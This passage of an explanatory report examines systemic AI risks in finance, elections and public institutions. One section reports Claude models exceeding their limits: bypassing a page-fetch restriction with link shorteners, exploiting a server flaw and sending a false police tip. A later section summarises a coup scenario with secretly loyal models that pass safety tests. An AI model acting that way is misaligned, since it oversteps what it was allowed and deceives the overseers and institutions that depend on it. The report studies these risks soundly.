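| Act within fixed rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% | 2 |

Most agents help staff with office work or write software. No more than 9 per cent of firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as trading, making payments or approving outcomes for customers. This fits the Bank's judgement in November that systemically important parts of finance still make only limited use of agents.

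The figures are less reassuring than they look. They give a large trading company the same weight as a small insurer, and they cover only Britain, while a sell-off could begin in New York. Much trading is already automated by programs that are not considered AI agents, and some AI-based funds change their investments much faster than traditional ones. Only about half of the 105 firms reported monitoring their AI continuously or reviewing it periodically.

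The survey also found signs that firms depend on the same suppliers. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35 per cent in 2024. The three largest cloud computing suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud supplier relationships that firms reported. An outage at one of them could therefore interrupt trading at many firms, even if their models made different trades.

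### An agent failure that stayed local

Firms are right to be cautious, because agents sometimes get around the limits people set for them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real organisations' systems. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and reached data that should have required a token or a fee. It also used link shorteners to get around limits on its page-fetching tool.

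Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a killing and that it had seen someone matching a description. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects. The company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

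The harm stayed local because a false tip doesn't lead other police departments to send false tips, and an unwanted form gives nobody else a reason to act. But a false order in a market changes a price, and other programs respond to that price within milliseconds. The same kind of mistake could spread if the agent controlled a large amount of money or made the mistake for thousands of customers.

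Finding a mistake quickly also matters more in finance. A false tip does little further damage while it goes unchecked, but Knight lost about $10 million for every minute its orders kept running.

Although minor, the case of the shortened web addresses suggests that an agent may look for a way around a limit if it treats the limit as an obstacle. A bank should therefore not rely on instructions inside the agent to cap what it spends. A cap is safer in a separate system that the agent cannot change, such as the one that releases payments.

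### From a crash to a crisis

Researchers have shown that learning programs can collude in simulated markets, and Anthropic's report shows that agents can exceed their instructions on real websites. Neither finding demonstrates that AI can crash a market. Older automation has caused sudden crashes, but modern AI agents have not caused any known market crash.

Borrowed money can turn a crash into a systemic event. Suppose a fund buys $1 billion of shares with $100 million of its own money and $900 million of loans. A 6 per cent fall costs it $60 million, leaving it with $940 million of shares and only $40 million of its own money. If prices recover in twenty minutes, as they did in 2010, its lenders may do nothing. If prices stay down and the lenders insist on the original ratio of $1 of the fund's own money to every $10 of shares, the fund can keep only $400 million of shares and has to sell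 the other $540 million. Those sales push prices down for other funds in the same position. Banks that lent to those funds could then lose money and cut their lending to everyone else.

How long a fall lasts matters as much as its size. AI could shorten a crash if some models start buying when prices are absurdly low. It could also prolong one if most models keep selling, or if owners switch off models whose behaviour they cannot explain. Adrian warns that opaque models will make it harder for the authorities to explain what is happening in a crisis.

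After 2010, American regulators added limits on how far an individual share's price can move within minutes and revised the rules for stopping the whole market. Trading now pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day, pauses again at 13 per cent, and stops for the day at 20 per cent. These circuit breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and the market kept working.

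China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading pause after a 5 per cent fall and an early close after 7 per cent. The two thresholds were so close that investors rushed to sell before the market shut. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, once after less than half an hour, and the authorities then abandoned the rule.

A pause helps if something changes while trading is stopped. In the 2010 Flash Crash, a five-second pause was enough for buyers to come back. If a hundred models all respond to the same bad news by selling, they may still be selling when trading resumes. A pause would still give people time to check whether the news was true, which would help most after a forged report. Breeden has also raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.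 Switching off only the AI models would also be risky, because some of them would be buying, and the Flash Crash got worse when firms withdrew their trading programs.

Position limits work best against a failure like Knight's. The account where its unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. A working limit would have stopped the firm within seconds. Position limits do much less against herding, because if each of the 100 funds in the earlier example stays within a $10 million limit, together they can still sell $1 billion.

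More varied models would reduce that total. Cutting the correlation between the funds' decisions from 0.1 to 0.02 would lower the typical imbalance from $330 million to about $170 million. But each fund has little reason to accept a less accurate model for the sake of the market. Adrian advises regulators not to add to the problem by favouring a short list of approved AI suppliers. He also wants them to include AI trading in their stress tests and to collect data on which models firms depend on. Without that data, regulators would not know whether dozens of competing AI funds were trading independently or relying on the same few models.

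## Can AI persuasion and fabricated media undermine elections?

Voters who learn after polling day that a story was false cannot change their votes, whereas traders who spot a false price can profit by correcting it, often within minutes. AI could affect an election by changing how people vote, misleading them about facts, or making them doubt everything they see, including the result.

Campaigns exist to persuade people, so an election can still work as intended even if a chatbot persuades enough voters to change the result. But if a foreign government or an AI company did this secretly, the losers would have good reason to reject the result.

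Misleading people about facts usually harms only a candidate and the voters who believed the story. The harm would become systemic if the deception kept large numbers of people from voting, for example through forged announcements that polling stations had closed. Doubt about the result is the most direct route to systemic harm, because an election settles who governs only if most of the losing side accepts the outcome. That doubt also carries over to later elections, since people who believe one count was rigged have a reason to distrust the next.

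### How persuasive are chatbots?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on a total of 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

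A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for a version from the previous August that is thought to be the same size. Using ten times as much computation in training would add only an estimated 1.6 points, so how a developer trains a model seems to matter more than how large it is. Giving the model information about the person it was trying to persuade added less than half a point on average. A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

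Instructing models to use facts and evidence made them most persuasive, but it also made some of them less accurate. With that instruction, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because a model told to invent facts became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, suggests in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model asked for many claims runs out of true ones.

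Hackenburg and colleagues also had a small open-weight model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and used a version of GPT-4o to choose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The small model was trained with about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, a thirteenth of the EU's compute threshold. Even allowing for the help from GPT-4o, training compute looks like a poor guide to persuasive ability.

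Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change voters' support for candidates in an experiment that *Nature* published in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Polskie Radio reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump. Those shifts were about four times as large as the effect of campaign videos in earlier experiments.

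The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. In The Star's *Studies* (2025), Rand says roughly one in ten respondents in those countries changed how they said they would vote. The effect was weaker but still evident a month later, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

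*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Their advantage came mainly from how much they could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, debaters who had practised against AI were as persuasive as the models.

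When the same researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a campaign would do best to hold its conversations shortly before polling day.

A change of opinion may also be a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no sign that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. Lin's team asked people how they would vote, which is closer to behaviour than a rating but does not show how they actually voted.

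### Why a paid conversation is not a campaign

All these researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot about an assigned topic. A real campaign has to find people willing to do that, and most people use chatbots for other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much this difference matters.

Researchers built a chatbot with the main features of commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and users in one of these groups also had a single,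 openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from the single open conversation. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted opinions by 21 percentage points, while covert persuasion shifted them by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero.

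The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise it were no more persuaded than the rest. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open one. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

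Elections may offer even fewer opportunities for AI persuasion. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. People who do raise politics tend to follow it closely and have firm opinions. The researchers deliberately chose a policy on which few Americans have firm opinions.

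A determined company could do more than the researchers did. They changed only the chatbot's instructions and told it to be restrained, but a developer could also train a model to persuade or steer it towards biased sources. People may also come to ask chatbots about politics more often. Still, this study is the best evidence so far on covert persuasion in everyday use, and it suggests that the earlier experiments greatly overstate what a chatbot could do unnoticed.

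### From opinion to votes

The number of votes a chatbot wins depends on how many people it reaches, how many of them talk to it, and how much it changes their minds. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) identifies getting people to talk as the main obstacle. In its test, advertisements on Meta's platforms offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, 73 (0.88 per cent) wrote at least two messages. An earlier experiment by the same team suggested that such a conversation would still raise support by about 5 percentage points weeks later.

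Suppose that a state has 5 million voters and that one candidate is on course to win by 20,000 votes. The rival's campaign shows the same advertisement to 4 million people:

4,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.05 ≈ 1,800 votes.

If all of those people would otherwise have voted for the leader, the gap narrows by twice that number, or 3,600, and the leader still wins comfortably.

Now suppose instead that 2 million of the voters use a chatbot whose owner secretly favours the rival. The 1-point shift that Velez and colleagues estimated already includes users who never saw a persuasive message, so the rival gains

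2,000,000 × 0.01 = 20,000 votes.

That could close a gap of up to 40,000 votes and reverse the result. But the true shift might be zero, and views of candidates are probably harder to change than views of basic income. If they were ten times harder to change, the rival would gain 2,000 votes. That would be too few to reverse the result here, but more than enough in Florida in 2000, when George W. Bush won by 537 votes.

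A weak effect on millions of people can therefore win more votes than a strong effect on a few thousand. This is a reason to watch the most widely used chatbots at least as closely as the most persuasive ones. The owners of widely used chatbots would also gain a good deal of political power if they could tilt elections this way.

Cost is a weaker argument for alarm. Chen and colleagues estimated that each vote gained would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary video advertising. But they assumed that videos keep only 1 per cent of their experimental effect in the real world, while chatbots keep all of it. The median expert they consulted put the figure for video at 14 per cent. At that rate, a vote gained through video would cost about $7, far less than through a chatbot.

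### Would swarms of agents get round the limits?

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) argues that AI agents working together would be a new kind of threat. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

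Older influence campaigns needed large staffs and still reached few people. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think a swarm of AI agents could overcome some of the limits on human operators by joining online communities, posting around the clock, and testing many versions of a message to find the ones that work.

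AI might sway voters without winning any arguments, because people judge what is true partly by what others seem to think. Suppose 100 residents of a town are discussing an election online, and 30 of them think officials rigged the count. If 100 fake accounts join in and agree with the 30, then 130 of the 200 participants, or 65 per cent, appear to believe it. The suspicion now looks like the majority view, although no resident has seen any new evidence.

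In the worst case that Schroeder and colleagues describe, a swarm spreads doubts about electoral commissions and courts until the public will tolerate postponing an election or rejecting a certified result. They say this could happen, depending on conditions such as how platforms behave.

The weak results for covert chatbots are only slight evidence against this argument, because a swarm would join existing political discussions and imitate a crowd rather than an assistant. But nobody has measured such a swarm changing an election, and fake accounts have to get real people to see their posts. Testing a single model would reveal little about the threat, which depends on how someone combines many agents and where those agents post.

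### The sceptical case

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people have overestimated generative AI's influence on elections. In 2024, when many countries voted, the large effects some had predicted did not appear, and older sources of influence mattered more.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, after examining every example in a database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A candidate with laryngitis, for instance, had openly used a copy of his own voice. They estimated that making something similar to any of the other 39 without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

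In the best-known American case of AI-fabricated election media, a recorded call in January 2024 used a copy of Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. The man who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. An impersonator could have recorded the same message. The consultant behind the call faced a $6 million fine.

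Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the supply of false material was never the main limit on its influence. Someone has to distribute it, and the people who believe it mostly agreed with its message already. In the 2024 American election, one group that tracks misinformation found seven times as many fakes made without AI as with it.

This argument is persuasive about forged pictures and recordings but less so about conversations, where AI lowers the cost much more. A 14-minute conversation with a person paid £12 an hour costs £2.80, while Chen and colleagues paid about five cents for the computation behind each of their AI conversations. A database of known fakes would also miss any that nobody recognised. Linzer and Harper (2025) agree in *Countdown to the Midterms* that 2024 passed without the catastrophe some had feared, but warn against mistaking that for stability.

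The argument also doesn't cover doubt about genuine evidence, as Kapoor and Narayanan recognise. They consider it a real danger that powerful people can dismiss such evidence as AI-generated, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. In 2024, Donald Trump claimed that photographs of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris were AI fakes. The crowd was real, and thousands of people had seen it (Atlantic Council, 2024). Months of earlier public warnings about a flood of AI deception may have made his false claim easier to believe.

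### Romania annuls a vote

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the clearest recent example of an election failing to serve its purpose. On 24 November, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom polls had placed well behind, won the first round with about 23 per cent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Intelligence documents that the president released soon afterwards described payments to influencers, cyberattacks on election systems, and a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote.

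On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the first round, in which more than nine million people had voted. Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the run-off. The authorities later barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025.

The court cited the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" in the campaign among its reasons but did not explain what the AI had done. The public evidence points mainly to coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's recommendations, and nobody has shown that generative AI was essential. TikTok does use machine learning to decide which videos people see, but such systems long predate today's chatbots.

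The case supports the sceptics' view that distribution matters more than production. It also supports Schroeder and colleagues' concern about coordinated accounts, although people could run such a campaign without a swarm of AI agents. Whether the campaign changed the result is unknown. Fewer than 3,000 votes separated the candidates in second and third place, so even a small effect could have decided who reached the run-off.

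The harm was systemic because the election failed to produce a president and many Romanians lost confidence in the process. But the court's decision, not the TikTok campaign, stopped the election. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based only on classified intelligence. If voters cannot see the evidence, the losing side has less reason to accept the decision. An attacker who mainly wanted disorder might even welcome being discovered, since discovery could lead a court to annul the election.

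### The American midterms of 2026

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90 per cent of the advertisements.

Earlier counts show how quickly the total grew. In early October, Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, described their own tracking of the campaign. Ten days later, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 advertisements and at least $137 million of spending, as Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reported. The average was therefore

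$137 million ÷ 220 ≈ $620,000

for each advertisement. AI can make a video very cheaply, but campaigns still had to pay for people to see it, much as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect.

More than 70 per cent of the AI campaign videos did not tell viewers that AI was involved, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. No federal rule required disclosure, and state laws varied. Some campaigns produced deepfakes of their opponents, but others only used AI in place of stock footage, so a missing label does not prove deception.

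Dale Leal (2026) reported in late October, in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, that the effect on the election was still unknown. No estimate published since shows that these ads changed a result. There is also no obvious reason why a video would persuade more people because it was made with AI, and earlier research found that ordinary campaign advertising has small effects. The spending shows that campaigns have adopted AI, but it does not show that the elections failed.

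### What would protect an election?

On the first of the four questions, researchers have shown that chatbots can change the opinions of people who agree to talk to them, but nobody has shown that a swarm can turn a population against a fair result. On the second, Romania suffered systemic harm, but AI's role in it remains unproven, and the other known cases stayed local. Wider harm is most plausible when a race is close and the public already distrusts officials. For example, a forgery could do real damage during a recount even if it would be harmless after a landslide.

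Outside auditors could look for covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same political questions and checking whether its answers shift. Velez and colleagues point out that such persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. The check would work without a capability threshold for persuasion, which OpenAI no longer includes in its framework and Google DeepMind treats as exploratory. It would be much less useful against an open-weight model that a campaign ran privately.

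To counter AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look for suspicious coordination instead of judging whether each post is true. This avoids having a company or government decide what is true, but real supporters also coordinate. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 10 million genuine accounts would affect 100,000 real people, perhaps in the last week of a campaign. Suspending them could give the losing side a legitimate complaint.

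The strongest protection against doubt about an election result is the way the election is run. If voters mark paper ballots, observers from every party watch the count, and officials check a sample by hand, people can weigh a forged video of ballot-stuffing against evidence that the losing side helped collect. Courts can help by stating in advance what would justify annulling a vote, and by publishing the evidence if they ever annul one.

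## Can AI overload public institutions or help someone seize them?

Between elections, people influence and challenge their governments by commenting on proposed rules, going to court and appealing official decisions. AI could overload these channels with text. Within government, it could also make bad decisions about huge numbers of people or let a small group govern without anyone else's cooperation.

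### Fake comments

American agencies must usually invite public comments before changing a rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021).

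Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 49 cents each. The companies it hired copied names and addresses they had already collected and claimed that those people had agreed to take part. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality, and another 1.6 million came from a source that investigators could not identify.

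About 9.3 million of the fake comments therefore favoured keeping the rules and 8.5 million favoured repealing them, but the FCC repealed the rules anyway. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, argues that such fakes do little harm because comments are not votes. An agency is supposed to decide on the law, the facts and the quality of the arguments, and the article says it is "impossible to fake a useful comment".

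AI weakens that argument because it can give every fake comment its own plausible reasoning and evidence, which somebody then has to check. Only about 800,000 of the 22 million comments the FCC received were unique. At two minutes each, reading those would take about 15 people a full year. If all 22 million had been different, it would have taken about 400 people.

Schneier on Security (2021) points out that investigators caught the 2017 campaigns because they were crude. Agencies can find near-identical comments with software that looks for shared strings of words. But *DOCKET* (2026), a project that collects comments on American federal rules, warns that AI rewriting defeats this method and that reliable detection remains unsolved.

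A much smaller campaign may have had more effect. In June 2025 the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles region was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, which it expected to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The agency usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing this one through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The board rejected the proposal 7 to 5. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, people inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board.

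Agency staff wrote to a few of the supposed senders to check. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the emails. Five replies are too few to estimate how many emails were fake, and it is unclear what AI contributed. The board also had other reasons to hesitate, since almost 40 local governments opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court.

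The two cases suggest that an institution's vulnerability depends on how it uses the messages people send it. The FCC could dismiss millions of comments because it was not tallying them, but a board of politicians is more likely to treat 20,000 emails as a sign of what voters want.

### More lawsuits without lawyers

Courts are less free to ignore what they receive, because a judge has to deal with every lawsuit. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without lawyers brought 11.3 per cent of these cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and an average of 16.9 per cent afterwards. By the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, the share had reached 22.3 per cent. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found a similar rise.

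The timing does not prove that AI was the cause. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts, since both would reflect any general change in how a district's courts operated. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more outside prison than among prisoners, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends. But a court official quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* suggests that rising consumer debt may have driven people to court. The comparison cannot rule that out, because debt would also mostly affect people outside prison.

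The text of the filings gives more direct evidence. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that Shah and Levy detected AI-generated text in 0.1 per cent of the filings they analysed from 2019 to 2022, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in early 2026. AI detectors make mistakes, but a constant error rate would not produce such a steep rise.

AI does not seem to help these people win. Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints that had the vocabulary and uniform sentence lengths typical of AI. They cited more law than other complaints. But among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged complaints, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. People who would once have given up may now be bringing weaker cases. Some of them will still have good claims, and a court that made filing harder would shut them out too.

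So far the courts are under strain but still working. The average number of new civil cases per quarter rose by only 2.9 per cent, from 36,697 to 37,765, because cases with lawyers fell slightly. The workload has probably grown faster. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* reports that self-represented cases now contain more motions for judges to consider. If a self-represented case takes twice as much of a judge's time as one with lawyers, the total workload has risen by about 8 per cent.

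Whether 8 per cent matters depends on how busy the courts already were. The same is true of benefit offices, where AI can help people write claims and appeals. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with cases arriving at random and one official handling them in turn, the average number of open cases is

load ÷ (1 − load),

where the load is the share of the official's time that the cases take up. An official who is busy half the time has one open case on average, and 20 per cent more claims would raise that to 1.5. For an official who is busy 80 per cent of the time, the same increase would raise the average from 4 open cases to 24.

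People can overload public institutions without AI. After the 2020 election, activists sent American election offices so many public records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents.

### Government as a loop

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, citizens tell institutions what they want through votes, comments, lawsuits and protests. In the processing stage, institutions turn this input into decisions. In the feedback stage, they announce and explain those decisions so that people can challenge them and decide what to ask for next. The paper names seven ways AI could break the loop.

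| Threat | How it works |
|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people rely on a few similar models, so public debate contains fewer ideas |
| Belief reinforcement | Chatbots that aim to please make each user's existing views harder to change |
| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap submissions exceed what officials can read |
| Epistemic flood | False or unverified material spreads faster than anyone can check it |
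| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an AI system reached an official decision |
| Normative centralization | Governments that buy AI also adopt its developer's values |
| Power concentration | Institutions that need citizens less have less reason to listen to them |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that better-behaved models would not remove all of these threats. If a harmless model helped a million real citizens write sincere, well-argued comments, officials still could not read them all, and they could no longer treat a careful letter as a sign that the writer cares strongly. Checking identities would stop fake names but would not solve either problem.

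If agencies filter strictly enough to stop mass AI-generated submissions, they will also reject some from real citizens. Longer forms or paid priority services would cut the volume but favour people with time and money. Officials could use AI to sort the submissions, but a biased system would then determine who gets heard.

The loop helps show that an institution can fail even if each letter and each model is acceptable. The claim that all seven threats are already visible is harder to judge, because the paper supports it mainly with examples and theory rather than measurements of institutions that have stopped functioning. The paper proposes simulations to find the volume at which a comment system breaks down. So far, the evidence on overload shows more work for institutions and perhaps one distorted decision in California, but no systemic harm.

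### Simple programs with too much authority

The worst documented failures of automated government happened before modern AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which went national in 2016, was meant to find people who had under-reported their earnings while receiving benefits. Their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The program divided a yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

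Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The yearly total was A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. To the program, this person seemed to have hidden

13 × A$1,000 = A$13,000

of earnings while on benefits. The agency then expected the person to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

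Staff had checked about 20,000 cases a year before the automated scheme, which sent up to 20,000 letters a week. Without a legal basis, the government claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million of it.

The agency took more than three years to correct the practice. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful. From 2017, a tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The agency accepted each defeat but did not change the rule, and other people could not rely on the rulings because they were not public. It stopped using averages as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

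An administrative error became a political scandal because ministers and senior officials kept defending the scheme. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The Dutch tax authority applied a harsh rule to childcare benefit claims. From 2013 it also used a model that learned from past cases to score the claims by their risk of error or fraud. Officials checked the claims with the highest scores but could not see why they had scored high. Not having Dutch nationality was one of the factors that raised a score.

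The officials, not the model, demanded the money back. They read the law as requiring parents to repay everything they had received if they could not prove they had paid their own small share of the childcare costs. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not document a €500 payment might owe the full €10,000. Many families fell deep into debt. An early estimate was 26,000 wronged parents, and the state later recognised more than 40,000.

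The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament. The government resigned the following month, although the prime minister, Mark Rutte, returned to office after the next election.

Both scandals were systemic within their benefit systems, because bodies meant to support families pushed many of them into debt unlawfully or unfairly. Neither stopped the state as a whole from working. The harm spread through common exposure, since one bad rule applied to everyone.

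Robodebt's central step was simple division, and the Dutch model only ranked claims, so no compute or capability threshold would have covered either program. The harm came from the authority officials gave the results and from how hard it was for people to challenge them.

More capable AI might have noticed that averaging was wrong, but it could also have made the mistake harder to expose. A tribunal could explain Robodebt's flaw in a sentence because the rule was simple. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that a language model can write a convincing explanation for each decision that does not reflect how the model reached it. They add that there may be too many decisions to review one by one, and that trade secrets may keep outsiders from examining the model.

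One proposal, "Institutional Safety Levels", would base safeguards on what a public body lets AI do. A court that used AI for research memos would need few safeguards. If the court let AI recommend sentences or bail, it would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, have a person approve each decision and allow appeals. The Dutch case shows that human approval is not enough. Officials did look at the claims, but they also needed to know why a claim had been selected and to be free to forgive a small mistake. Publishing appeal rulings would also help, because repeated rulings against an agency could then stop a bad rule before it affected hundreds of thousands of people.

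### Taking power without soldiers or officials

A leader who wants to seize power illegally normally needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep the state running, and most of those who disagree to stay quiet. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament, many of the soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after announcing it.

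Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of state could replace people who might refuse with systems that would not. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a plot needs 20 people and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all 20 go along is

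0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent.

If AI replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe a plot in which the leaders of an AI company secretly train models to be loyal to them. The models pass every safety test, the armed forces install them in military robots, and the robots later turn on the government. In another version, a few people have sole access to AI that is better than any human expert at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They use it to gain power until nobody can stop them.

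To replace the people a coup needs, AI would have to operate weapons and run government departments reliably for long periods. AI models already have some of the other skills to a degree, and can find and exploit serious software flaws and change people's minds in conversation. The plotters would also need control over armed forces or essential systems, and an advantage over everyone who might resist. If parliament, the courts and rival commanders controlled equally good AI, the plotters' AI would be much less dangerous.

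Most of the proposed defences therefore concern who controls the AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers forbid their models to help with coups, share access to their best systems, and let outsiders check for secret loyalties. They want governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers, so that one secret loyalty could not affect every system.

### Losing influence without a coup

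*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process that no one has to plan. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, think, buy things and pay taxes. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each step may look sensible. For example, automating its tax office saves a government money, and refusing to do so would leave it behind its rivals. People could keep the right to vote while elections had less and less influence over the decisions that affect them, and by the time they objected, they might have little bargaining power left.

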